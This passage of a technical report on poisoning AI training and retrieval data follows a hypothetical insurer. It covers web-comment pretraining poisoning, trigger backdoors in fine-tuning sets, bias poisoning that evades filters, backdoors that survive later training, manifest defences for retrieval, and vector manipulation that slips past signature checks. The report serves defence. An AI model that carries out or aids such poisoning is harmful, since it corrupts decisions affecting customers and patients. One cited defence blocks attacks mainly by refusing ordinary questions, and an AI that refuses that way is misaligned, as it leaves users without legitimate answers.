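At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training set, which is feasible with automated posting. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so comments could in principle reach about twice as many as Wikipedia accounts for.

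The filters removed most pages but showed little sign of detecting the poison. Pages passed 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% of the time with planted ones. The filters assess each page as a whole, so a planted comment on a good page usually passes with it. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text, which would require the developer to record who wrote each part of a page.

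The 0.13% estimate is probably high for an attacker without accounts on these sites. In a related count, only about 84,000 of 373,000 pages with comments let people post without an account. Applying that share would lower the estimate to about 0.03%. Graf and colleagues also did not post their comments on live websites, where moderators or spam filters might have removed them. The 250 figure comes from long documents full of gibberish, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words of plain English. Neither study showed that 250 short comments can plant a backdoor.

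Some kinds of outside content don't reach the training data. Graf and colleagues checked more than a million advertising slots in archived pages and found no text advertisements, because these load only after a browser runs the page's scripts.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. In a test of this step, gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, but false or biased claims survived in 65.3%. Rewriting would therefore remove most poison of the kind used in the 250-document study but leave most false or biased claims in place.

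### From the training set to the model's answers

Graf and colleagues also tested whether planted opinions affect a finished model. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing claims favouring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to text favouring the attacker's choice. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

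The largest model scored 52.5% without poison, 63.7% when 0.001% of its training tokens came from the planted claims, and 71.5% at 0.1%. For a model of this size, 0.001% is about 520,000 tokens, not much more than the 250 documents in the other study contained.

Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers trained the model on clean instruction-following examples. The largest model then scored 53.6% and 54.0% at the two doses, compared with 51.3% for an unpoisoned model. Smaller models kept more of the bias. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so we can't tell from these results whether a much larger one would also lose most of the bias.

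In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a training set with false medical claims. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors but scored as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks. A hospital choosing a model by its benchmark scores would not have noticed the difference. Unlike a backdoor, this poisoning needs no trigger, so it can affect any patient who asks about a topic the false claims cover.

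### Poisoning a fine-tuning set

A company that fine-tunes works with thousands of examples instead of billions of pages, and each example has more influence. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more. They fitted this formula to the success rate:

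ASR ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 for an 80% success rate, and about 34 in a set of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so the small difference between these numbers matters more than their exact values.

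When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, the language-switching backdoor succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The training settings mattered more than the size of the set. In sets of 1,000, the number of poisoned examples needed fell from 90 to 20 as the researchers raised the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model's weights.

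Poisoned examples worked best when mixed evenly through the training data. When Souly and colleagues put them all at the start and continued training on clean data, the backdoor faded almost completely after 100,000 clean examples.

*PoisonForge* (2026), a set of tests for poisoned fine-tuning, found that only ten poisoned examples, 1% of the training set, produced the attacker's result 38.8% of the time on average across 12 models. The poison affected one type of task and left the others looking normal, so a general check of the model could easily miss it.

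Suppose the insurer fine-tuned its model on 20,000 past claims. Sixty poisoned claims would be 0.3% of the set, and a fraud ring could plausibly submit that many. But the ring would control only the customer's text, because staff recorded the decisions. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the attacker wrote both the request and the answer the model learned to give. At the insurer, an employee or contractor who prepares the training examples would come closest to having that control, so the insurer should record who prepared each example as well as which customer it came from.

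Adding clean data is an unreliable remedy. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, describe cases in which it made a backdoor appear. In one, they trained a model on examples of cheating on coding tasks, all with the same unusual instruction at the top. They classed about 7% of the model's responses as misaligned, close to the rate for a model without this training. When they added normal examples without the instruction, so that only 20% of the set was poisoned, the rate rose to 16% when the prompt included the instruction.

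Clarke and colleagues explain that the model learns to connect the bad behaviour with the trigger only when the training data also includes clean examples without the trigger. A supplier's dataset can therefore pass a test alone but cause the bad behaviour when a customer combines it with other data, so the customer needs to test the model it trained on the final mixture. The experiments used small models and specially built datasets, so they don't show how common the problem is.

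### When poisoned examples look harmless

The attacks described so far leave something in the data that a reader could in principle notice, such as gibberish, a trigger phrase or a false claim. In *Phantom Transfer* (February 2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues made fine-tuning sets in which the individual examples looked like ordinary short answers to everyday requests. Models trained on them still became biased in favor of a target the attacker had chosen, such as Ronald Reagan, Catholicism or the United Kingdom.

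The main tests used about 52,000 everyday prompts and four models, including GPT-4.1. Draganov and colleagues asked each trained model to name its favourite person, religion or country in 50 wordings. They tried 11 treatments of the data. One removed a random tenth of the examples for comparison, and none of the other ten reliably stopped the attack.

For GPT-4.1 and Catholicism, the results were as follows. Models trained on clean data almost never named the target.

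| Treatment of the poisoned data | Answers naming Catholicism |
|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 64% |
| Filtering by a language model that knew the method and the target | 66% |
| Rewriting of every answer by another language model | 44% |

A word-frequency filter and a language-model judge caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset, but they flagged at most 6% of the examples in this one, about the same rate as for clean data. Even a classifier trained on samples of the poison stopped the attack for only one of four targets.

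The main tests favoured the attacker because every example in the training set was poisoned, as if the organization had bought the whole set from a hostile supplier. The attack changed the model's preferences. Draganov and colleagues did not test whether the same method could make a model write unsafe code or approve a false claim, or whether human reviewers would notice a pattern.

In this attack, the percentage of poisoned examples mattered more than their number, unlike in the 250-document study. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had about the same effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. A company can therefore weaken such an attack by limiting the share of its fine-tuning data that comes from any one supplier. That limit would help much less against an ordinary backdoor, which may need only a few dozen examples.

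Filtering the text of each example can't be the only defence if the poison isn't visible there. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining it with records of where data came from, checks on the dataset as a whole, and tests of the trained model. Asking the model directly about its preferences exposed the simple version of the attack every time, but also raised suspicion about a clean model 30% of the time. Direct questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

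### Inheriting a backdoor from a bought model

An organization that buys a model inherits whatever the developer failed to remove and anything added by a company that adapted the model before selling it. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that poisoned datasets and model files can let an attacker run code through a coding agent. The buyer of a model file is therefore exposed even if the pretraining data was clean.

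Further training with clean data sometimes removes a backdoor. Souly and colleagues took a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with the language-switching backdoor and trained it on examples that directly corrected the behaviour. With 100 or more such examples, the backdoor's success rate fell below 30%. Similar training brought it almost to zero in Pythia. But the researchers knew which behaviour to correct, which a buyer normally wouldn't. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on preferences between answers also deactivated a backdoor planted at the previous training stage, in models with up to 8 billion parameters.

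Hu and colleagues' agents, however, kept their backdoors through all three stages of clean training. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning software agents on clean examples greatly reduced inherited backdoors, but later reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task, could preserve what was left and in some settings strengthened it. The insurer may weaken an inherited backdoor by fine-tuning on its own claims, but it has no good way to confirm that the backdoor is gone.

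Labelling the insurer's own files would not help here, because the poison is already in the model's weights. The insurer can ask the developer for assurances about the training data, and it can limit the damage by controlling what the agent may do. Hu and colleagues favour the second approach, since a backdoored agent still has to carry out a visible action. The insurer would therefore check each payment against the rules before sending it, regardless of the explanation in the model's output.

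## Making the inventory and assigning labels

The insurer can't check the text behind a model it bought, but it can list everything else that its agent learns from or retrieves. For each source, the list needs to name the owner, everyone who can write to the source, the agents that use it and the decisions that depend on it. The owner answers questions about the source and corrects it. Anyone with write access could plant text there, and how much harm that text could do depends on the decisions the source informs.

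Few organizations start with such a list. In the survey for Thales' *2026 Data Threat Report* (2026), only 34% of organizations knew where all their data was and 39% could fully classify it, according to SC Media's *Identity, AI risks dominate 2026 threat landscape*. Thales sells data security products and commissioned the survey, so it has an interest in the result. In *AGL-1*, a proposed model for governing company AI systems, Sure (2026) suggests that the gap arises because departments set up assistants, vector databases and agents independently, and the company loses track of which data each one reads.

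The insurer has only one agent, so its inventory might look like this:

| Source | Owner | Who can write to it | What the agent uses it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rules | Head of claims | A few named staff | Deciding which claims to pay |
| Published policy wording | Legal team | Legal team | Deciding what a policy covers |
| Past claims | Claims records manager | Customers and claims staff | Comparing cases; fine-tuning |
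| Customer email | Customer service manager | Anyone | Reading requests and evidence |
| Web results | Agent's operator | Anyone | Checking repair prices |
| Support tickets | Customer service manager | Customers and staff | Finding answers to similar problems |
| Shared drives | Head of each department | Any employee | Searching when the rules give no answer |
| Agent memory | Agent's operator | The agent, from anything it reads | Recalling earlier conversations |
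| Cached answers | Agent's operator | The agent | Answering repeated questions |
| Feedback ratings | Agent's operator | Customers and staff | Choosing examples for later fine-tuning |

The last five rows are the easiest to miss. Customer ratings determine what the model learns if the insurer later fine-tunes on highly rated answers, even though they look like statistics. NSA therefore advises applying the same security standards to user feedback as to training data. Cached answers can remain after the document they came from is deleted. Tickets and messages hold a lot of text that people don't usually think of as documents. In a 2026 survey described by the Cloud Security Alliance, documents and files came to 73% of unstructured data, communications to 62% and logs to 43%. These figures can't be shares of one total because they add up to more than 100%, but they suggest that an inventory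 of documents alone would miss a lot.

### Two labels for each source

AWS's *Dataset access and versioning* recommends keeping a registry of datasets and sorting the data into levels, for example classified, confidential, proprietary and public. All four levels concern secrecy, although AWS presents the scheme as reducing the risk of manipulation. The insurer also needs an integrity scale. Four confidentiality levels and three integrity levels are enough.

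| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| **Confidentiality** | |
| Public | Anyone may read it |
| Internal | Any employee may read it |
| Confidential | Staff may read it if their job requires it |
| Restricted | Only named people may read it |
| **Integrity** | |
| Approved | The owner has approved this version as a basis for decisions |
| Attributed | A known employee, supplier or company system produced it, but nobody has approved it for decisions |
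| Unverified | An outsider wrote it, or nobody knows who did |

Applied to some of the insurer's data, the two scales give these results:

| Data | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy wording | Public | Approved |
| Payment rules | Confidential | Approved |
| Staff decisions in past claims | Confidential | Attributed |
| Customers' accounts in past claims | Confidential | Unverified |
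| Customer email | Confidential | Unverified |
| Anonymous tips about fraud | Restricted | Unverified |
| Web results | Public | Unverified |

A public document can need the highest integrity label. The policy wording is on the insurer's website, but if someone deleted the sentence that excludes slow leaks, the agent would start paying claims for slow leaks. The fraud tips need a high confidentiality label and a low integrity label, because very few people may read them and nobody should pay or refuse a claim because of one.

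A past claim contains text at two integrity levels, so the insurer has to label its parts separately. US agencies already mark each paragraph of a classified document with its own secrecy level. Paragraph labels also suit retrieval, because the software splits documents into passages anyway.

Integrity labels depend on who wrote the text, and the insurer can usually tell this from where the text arrived. It can label everything in the customer mailbox Unverified without opening any messages. Confidentiality labels are harder to assign by location, because one shared folder may hold both a lunch menu and a salary list.

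The NSA warns that an attacker who modifies metadata, the information that describes data, puts the AI system at risk. Labels are metadata, so the insurer should store them where a document's author can't edit them. Writing "Approved" at the top of an email should not change its label.

### Labels for derived data

When software makes something new out of labelled documents, the result needs labels too. Let x be the new item and s₁ to sₙ the sources that went into it. Number the confidentiality levels from 0 (Public) to 3 (Restricted) and the integrity levels from 0 (Unverified) to 2 (Approved). Then:

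C(x) = max C(sᵢ)

I(x) = min I(sᵢ)

A passage or an embedding has one source and copies that source's labels. A summary, a memory note or an entry in a knowledge graph may have several sources. If the agent compares a fraud tip (3, 0) with a staff decision (2, 1) and saves a note, the note is Restricted and Unverified.

Text written by a model needs one further limit. A model can misstate an approved rule, so its summary should rank no higher than Attributed until the rule's owner has checked it:

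I(x) = min(1, min I(sᵢ))

Government staff have long copied secrecy labels from source documents to new ones by hand, which US agencies call derivative classification. Few officials may decide that new information is secret, but most people with a security clearance may summarize or reuse classified material. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) says that the office's inspectors reviewed 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors in 34%. The most common error was a missing source list in a document that cited "multiple sources". An agent may combine dozens of passages in one answer, so the software has to record the sources as it retrieves them.

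### When output takes the level of its input

NSA's rule that output takes the classification of its input works well for one input, but when there are several, giving the output the highest confidentiality level among them can label far too much. If the agent reads one Restricted medical report at the start of a long session, every later answer in that session becomes Restricted, including one about office opening hours. The insurer can reduce the problem by starting a new session for each claim and retrieving only what the question needs. It can also let an authorized employee lower a label after reading the answer.

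The rule can also produce labels that are too low. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes an "aggregate" effect, in which an adversary works out something sensitive from separate pieces of declassified data. The same could happen with the insurer's inspection threshold, which is in the confidential payment rules. Suppose the insurer labels payment amounts and inspection dates Internal, since one claim gives little away. An employee who asks the agent to list both for a thousand claims can see the amount below which inspections stop. The output is labeled Internal because all its inputs were, but it reveals the Confidential threshold. The insurer would have to give the collection a higher label than its parts, or give a higher label to any answer that draws on more than a set number of claims.

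Fine-tuning on restricted records causes a more lasting problem. The trained weights are derived data, so a model trained on Restricted medical reports is itself Restricted. So is every answer it gives, because the model contributes to all of them. If these labels were ignored, any user of the model could try to extract the reports.

The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that in March 2026 a defence official described plans for AI companies to train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, models had used such data to answer questions but had not been trained on it. Training would take place in accredited data centres on a copy of the model. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Before using classified data, the Pentagon intended to test the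 models with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

These measures keep classified data away from outsiders but don't control which cleared staff can see which data. In Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*, Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy efforts at Google and OpenAI, said that if the whole department uses one model, it could expose restricted information to staff who aren't cleared for it. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September 2026 defence officials were describing early deployments of "military-tuned" models. These deployments don't show that the reported plan to train on classified data has gone ahead, because a developer can tune a model for military use with unclassified data.

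For most organizations, the simplest solution is to keep restricted records out of fine-tuning and leave them in the retrieval corpus, where each document keeps its own label and staff can delete it. If fine-tuning on them is worth the effort, the organization can make a separate model for people cleared to read all of the records.

The integrity formula doesn't work for model weights. Developers train language models on unverified web text, so taking the lowest level in the training data would make every model, and everything it writes, Unverified. The label would no longer distinguish an answer based on the payment rules from one based on a customer's email. It is more useful to label an answer by the documents in the prompt and record which model wrote it.

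### How accurately people label documents

Many companies have barely started labelling their files. Varonis' *Data Security Report Reveals 99% of Orgs Have Sensitive Information Exposed to AI*, a summary of the security vendor's 2025 report, found labelled files at only one company in ten. Governments provide better evidence about the accuracy of labels, because they have labelled documents for decades and employ inspectors to check them.

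The DoD Office of Inspector General's *DoD Policy and Training on Dissemination Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information* (2026) covers US defence documents that are sensitive but not classified. Each must have a block on its first page showing the type of information, the office it came from and any limit on who may receive it. Defence organizations reviewed their own documents and reported that the block was missing from 9% in 2023 and 11% in 2024. Auditors who examined 300 documents for a 2023 report found it missing from 48%.

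The auditors didn't use a statistical sample, so the 48% figure may not hold for the whole department. But the gap is wide enough that an organization shouldn't rely on departments to check their own labels. An independent check can be small, since a random sample of 400 labels will usually estimate an error rate of about 5% to within about two percentage points.

The older reviews counted missing blocks and wrong levels as separate faults. *Managing Sensitive Information*, a 2006 review by the US Government Accountability Office, examined 111 classified documents from the Office of the Secretary of Defense. It found at least one marking error in 83% and questioned the classification decision in 26%. The Federation of American Scientists' *Basic Failures Abound in Classification Program* reports that in fiscal year 2008 inspectors doubted the classification of over 25% of more than 1,000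 documents. These samples came from different offices, so they can't show whether labelling has improved since.

Poor instructions probably account for some of the errors. The Information Security Oversight Office also examined nine classification guides, which tell staff what level each kind of information needs, and found fault with eight. Two didn't give a level for every item, and three gave no specific reasons or left too much of the decision to the reader. At one agency with a sound guide, none of the employees interviewed knew it existed. For the insurer, a one-page table of sources and labels that staff consult is more useful than a long manual.

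### How accurately software labels documents

Reading a million documents by hand is impractical, and in a survey described by the Cloud Security Alliance, 37% of organizations planned to use AI for classification and labelling. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to sort documents into seven categories, including medical, financial, confidential and safe. The model chose the right category for 95.0% of 1,000 synthetic documents and 93.8% of 500 documents from other datasets. Two reviewers then rechecked a sample of 200, corrected mistakes in the reference labels and set aside five ambiguous cases. The model's accuracy on the rest was 90.8%.

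Fixed text patterns, which many older tools rely on, did much worse. A set of 48 patterns sorted 52.7% of the synthetic documents correctly and recognized none of the confidential or medical ones. Four commercial models from 2025 flagged 22–63% of the safe documents as sensitive. Dobrovolskyi gave all four the same prompt without adapting it to each model, and newer models have since replaced them, so this result is a poor guide to what a company could buy now.

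Accuracy was lower on real government documents. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) used 16,000 US diplomatic cables that officials had labelled when they wrote them. The models only had to classify each cable as sensitive or not. The best model, a fine-tuned version of BERT, was right 89.1% of the time and missed about 13% of the sensitive cables.

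Zainab and colleagues also showed how a test can make a classifier look better than it is. Many cables contained leftover markings, such as "(S)" for Secret at the start of a paragraph. A simple model that counts words scored 99.0% with these markings in the text and 86.3% after the researchers removed them. The higher score is no use to a company that needs to label documents without markings. Anyone could also fool a classifier that relies on markings by typing one into a document.

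A classifier may be even less accurate in a new organization. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (2026) cites earlier results in which a model's accuracy depended on whose documents, or which reviewer's labels, it was trained on. The insurer should therefore test any product on its own files before trusting the seller's accuracy figure.

Software labels more accurately when there are fewer items and their descriptions are clear. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), OpenAI's o1 model assigned security labels to the tools that an agent can use. It agreed closely with human labellers, scoring 0.95 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance and equals 1 for complete agreement. The model rated one web-browsing tool, which could help a phishing attack, low in sensitivity, while the humans rated it moderate. The researchers recommend that a person review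 the model's labels, which is practical for a list of tools or an inventory of sources.

The Pentagon is about to try automatic labelling on a larger scale. Lawrence reports that an October 2026 memorandum ordered a small deployment of an Air Force system, the Automated Classification Management Environment, within six months. If the pilot succeeds, the system will become the single reference for all the department's original classification decisions. Automation appeals to the department because it has a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told Lawrence that automation could reduce mislabelling but could also make mistakes faster.

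Even a good classifier makes many mistakes on a large corpus. If one is 95% accurate on the insurer's documents, the number of wrong labels is:

1,000,000 × (1 − 0.95) = 50,000

At the 89.1% that BERT achieved on the cables, it would be 109,000.

The kind of error also matters. Suppose 100,000 of the documents are sensitive and the classifier labels 95% of both sensitive and ordinary documents correctly.

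| | Labelled sensitive | Labelled ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 sensitive documents | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| 900,000 ordinary documents | 45,000 | 855,000 |

Almost a third of the 140,000 documents labelled sensitive are ordinary. Staff will notice these mistakes when they can't open a document they need. The 5,000 sensitive documents labelled ordinary do more damage and are much harder to find. Someone checking documents with that label at random would read about 170, on average, to find one. The insurer can prevent some of these errors by giving whole sources a minimum level, such as Confidential for every claim file, and letting the classifier raise a label but not lower it.

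### Labels that are too high or out of date

People also deliberately label documents too high, because nobody gets into trouble for being careful. The DoD Office of Inspector General grouped sensitive documents from four earlier evaluations into 40 types. Only 12 types had the required marking block, and all 12 limited who could receive the document. Eight of them restricted it to federal employees, or to federal employees and contractors, which rules out sharing it with Congress. The auditors blamed this partly on conflicting instructions and recommended "None" as the default limit.

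Over-classification makes an agent's answers worse. The search leaves out documents the user isn't cleared to read, so the agent either finds nothing or relies on a worse source. Staff then ask for exceptions or paste the text into an email, where it loses its label. The insurer can measure the effect by having an employee with full clearance ask the agent the same routine questions twice, once with full access and once with a claims handler's access. If the answers with the handler's access are worse because the search left out documents that handlers ought to see, the labels on those documents are too high.

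An integrity label that is set too high can lead the agent to trust text it shouldn't. A manager who is tired of the agent ignoring a shared drive might mark the whole drive Approved. Answers would probably improve at first, and nothing would look wrong until the agent relied on a file that any employee could have changed.

Labels also go out of date. Some of the 28 other document types that the DoD auditors examined still had "For Official Use Only", a marking from an older system. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the Public Interest Declassification Board objects that records of the 9/11 Commission remain classified more than two decades after the attacks, against the commission's wishes. A confidentiality label that should have expired has the same effects as one that was too high from the start.

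An outdated integrity label is more dangerous because the agent keeps working normally. Sure describes a customer-support agent that retrieves a superseded policy and follows it as instructed. At the insurer, last year's inspection rule might still be marked Approved after a new one replaces it. The warning signs are two Approved documents that contradict each other, or complaints about answers that would have been correct a year ago. Each Approved label needs a review date and, once a newer version exists, a link to the replacement. When the owner withdraws the old rule's label, every passage, summary, memory note and cached answer made from that rule has to lose the label too.

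## Recording where data came from and whether it has changed

The insurer needs a record of provenance to find everything made from a withdrawn rule. This record covers where data came from, who changed it and what was made from it. An attacker who can edit the documents may also be able to edit a record kept in a spreadsheet, so organizations use cryptographic tools that reveal changes.

### What each tool proves

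A hash function gives each file a short code, called a hash, that changes if the file does. With SHA-256, a common choice, the hash for "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The insurer can detect a change this way only if it keeps the original hash where an attacker cannot replace it.

A digital signature links the text to an approver. The approver's software combines the document's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact text, but the text may still be false, because the approver may have signed a mistake or a thief may have used the key. A withdrawn rule also keeps its valid signature, so the signature cannot show which version is current.

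An append-only log records changes in order. Each new entry can include the hash of the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, eᵢ is the new entry, and + means joining the two pieces of text. If someone alters entry 40, its hash changes and so does every later one. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the insurer should keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere else. NSA recommends checking the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the organization should stop the training and audit the data.

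A manifest lists the documents the organization has admitted, with the source and hash of each. A bill of materials lists the parts of a product, which for a language model include the datasets used to build it.

| Tool | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one hashed earlier | Who wrote it and whether it is true |
| Signature | Someone with a particular key approved this exact text | Whether the text is true or still current |
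| Append-only log | Nobody has rewritten the recorded history | Changes that nobody recorded |
| Manifest | The organization admitted this version | Whether it was right to do so |
| Bill of materials | What the supplier declared about the data | Whether the declaration is complete and correct |

These tools work well against tampering. In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) tested a combination of signatures, hashes, version checks and a log for protecting document updates sent to a small computer. The combination rejected all 12 attacks on the structure of an update. A separate content check did worse. It quarantined one harmless addition and mishandled a poisoned one.

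### One rule from receipt to answer

Suppose the insurer requires an inspection for burst-pipe claims with repair costs above $1,000, then raises that threshold to $1,500. This change produces version 4 of the inspection rule.

| Step | What happens | What the insurer records |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | The claims team uploads a PDF | Sender, time and hash of the file |
| Text extraction | Software turns the PDF into plain text | Hash of the text and version of the software |
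| Approval | The head of claims reads the text and signs it | Signature and the date the rule takes effect |
| Admission | Software checks the signature and adds version 4 to the manifest | Both labels, a link to version 3 and a log entry |
| Splitting | Software divides the text into passages | Hash of each passage and of the text it came from |
| Embedding | A model turns each passage into a vector | Model version, settings and passage hash |
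| Retrieval | A customer's question brings up the second passage | Question, passage hash and result of the manifest check |
| Answer | The agent says that a $1,200 repair needs no inspection | Links to every passage in the prompt |

The head of claims signs the extracted text because a PDF can contain words that are invisible to a human reader but still reach the agent. The insurer also needs the hash of the original file in case the extraction software drops a line.

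If someone later questions the answer, staff can use the record to find the passage, the version and the person who approved it. They can also find everything made from version 3, provided the software carried the links into summaries and memory notes.

Outside documents often come without a signature. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists other things to examine, including metadata, watermarks and signs of forgery. These may expose a careless fake, but asking the supposed sender to confirm the document is safer.

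### Web pages that change after someone checks them

Suppose the insurer's staff check a page of plumbing prices in March, and the software stores the page's hash. By June the domain has lapsed, and a fraudster has bought it and doubled the prices. When the agent downloads the page again, the hash no longer matches, so the software discards the new version. The NSA advises people who maintain datasets made up of web addresses to download the pages periodically and review or remove any that have changed.

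The check also rejects legitimate updates, so a page that changes every week will fail every week. The insurer can have staff approve each new version or let the agent use the stored March copy, which will gradually go out of date.

If nobody vetted the page, there is no trusted hash to compare it with. The insurer can hash a page that the agent finds through a live search, but if the page is already poisoned, the hash will match the poisoned text. NSA notes the same problem with datasets gathered by crawling the web. They have no vetted original, and a legitimate page may change by any amount between visits. The hash is still useful after an incident, since it can confirm that a saved copy is what the agent read.

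### A manifest tested on building regulations

Yingyan He's master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (November 2026), tested whether a manifest can keep planted text out of answers. LightRAG is an open-source retrieval system that stores passages and builds a knowledge graph. During indexing, a language model picks out things such as "escape stair", records how they relate, and writes a short description of each thing and relation. The system later gives the answering model both the passages and the descriptions.

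He indexed two volumes of UK government guidance, 850 passages in total, and wrote 150 questions, most of them with a number as the answer. He counted an attack as successful only if the answer gave the attacker's value and omitted the correct one. Planting five passages per question succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions. The correct value was missing from about 60% of the answers. A second attack, aimed at the relations in the graph, succeeded on 22 questions.

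The tests of defences used the second attack, with 72 poisoned questions asked three times each. The manifest filter gave each passage a trust score, which it combined with the passage's similarity to the question and a measure of how unusual it looked:

trust = w₁ · source + w₂ · hash − w₃ · new

The w terms are fixed weights. "Source" is 1 if the manifest lists the file, "hash" is 1 if its hash matches, and "new" is 1 if the system cannot trace the passage to the manifest. Otherwise, each is 0. Passages from listed documents scored 2 and planted ones scored −1, which kept the planted ones out of the prompt.

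| Defence | Attack success | Poisoned questions refused | Poisoned questions answered correctly | Other questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Manifest filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Comparing the graph with known values | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Comparing answers with their cited sources | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |

The last defence reduced attacks mainly by refusing to answer, and it made the system almost useless for ordinary questions. The manifest filter roughly doubled the number of correct answers to poisoned questions.

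Five of the 216 answers still gave the attacker's value with the filter on, although none of them cited a planted passage. In a later run, every full prompt captured for two of these questions contained the false claim in its graph descriptions. LightRAG had written those descriptions during indexing, before the filter acted. It merges text from several documents into one description and keeps no record of which document supplied which part.

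He found the same leak in a test with a real 2026 amendment to the fire safety guidance, using 20 questions that depended on the change. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment and 16 with it indexed and listed in the manifest. When the amendment was indexed but not listed, the filter blocked its passages, but the system still answered 17 correctly. For 14 of the 16 questions that He could check, the amendment's wording had reached the model through the graph descriptions.

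The filter therefore seemed to have no effect on the score only because it let the descriptions through. If it had blocked them too, the score would probably have fallen to around 3 out of 20. The filter also can't distinguish a forged amendment from a genuine new one, because it checks only whether the manifest lists the document.

The answering model could not tell them apart either. In a separate test without the filter, He planted forged 2026 amendments to three rules, one of which lowered the required guarding at roof edges from 1,100 to 1,000 mm. All 18 answers presented the forged value as the current rule. Most also mentioned the old value, so no attack counted as successful under the strict measure. Someone has to confirm that an amendment is genuine before adding it to the manifest.

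He recommends admitting documents through an authenticated and logged process before indexing them. For the insurer, this means an unlisted file must never reach the software that splits, embeds or summarizes documents. Genuine amendments need prompt review, or staff will work from old rules.

The result comes from one system, one language model and a small corpus. It also depended on the filter's settings. A version that used a different graph search to spot unusual passages lost 32 percentage points of accuracy on clean data, so the insurer would need to test a filter on ordinary questions before switching it on.

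### Signed text with manipulated vectors

A search compares vectors, so an attacker can change its results by altering a stored vector and leaving the approved text alone. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis studied offline systems that receive updates containing both text and precomputed vectors. The publisher signs the whole package, but the signature does not show that each vector matches its text. A dishonest insider at the publisher could send harmless text with vectors that make that text appear for the wrong questions.

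The receiving system can recompute each vector from its text and compare the result with the vector it received. Different processors give slightly different results, so the check has to allow a small difference, which an attacker can exploit. Suppose the correct passage's vector is at 40° to the question's vector and a competing passage's vector is at 44°. If the check allows a difference of 5°, the attacker can move the competing vector to 39°, and that passage will rank first.

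In general, let θ_g be the angle between the question and the correct passage, θ_c the angle to the nearest competitor, and τ the lowest cosine similarity that the check accepts. The attacker can win first place when:

θ_c − θ_g < arccos(τ)

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis used two embedding models to measure these gaps for questions from SQuAD, a standard test set based on Wikipedia. They included only questions for which the correct passage normally ranks first.

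| Lowest similarity accepted | Angle allowed | Questions exposed, BGE-M3 | Questions exposed, MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999976 | 0.04° | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 24.6% | 16.8% |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 74.9% | 54.7% |
| 0.904 | 25.3° | 100% | 98.4% |

The last row is the allowance MiniLM needed when it ran with low-precision arithmetic to save computing power. These figures assume the attacker knows the exact question and can prepare a vector for it, so they do not show that one altered package could redirect every question at once. An attacker who knew only other questions about the same passage could still redirect 81% and 44% of questions at the loosest setting.

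In a full test on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, the attacker added a note saying the requested information was unavailable. With the 25.3° allowance, correct answers fell from 75% to 39% and refusals rose from 13% to 50%. Correct answers hardly changed with the 2.6° allowance, because such a small shift rarely brought an unrelated note into the top three results.

Databases that compress their vectors have a similar weakness, because a check on them must also allow for compression errors. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis altered 60 vectors in a compressed index of 57,638 documents built with FAISS, a common search library. All 60 passed the check, and the attacker's document ranked first for 25% of the targeted questions.

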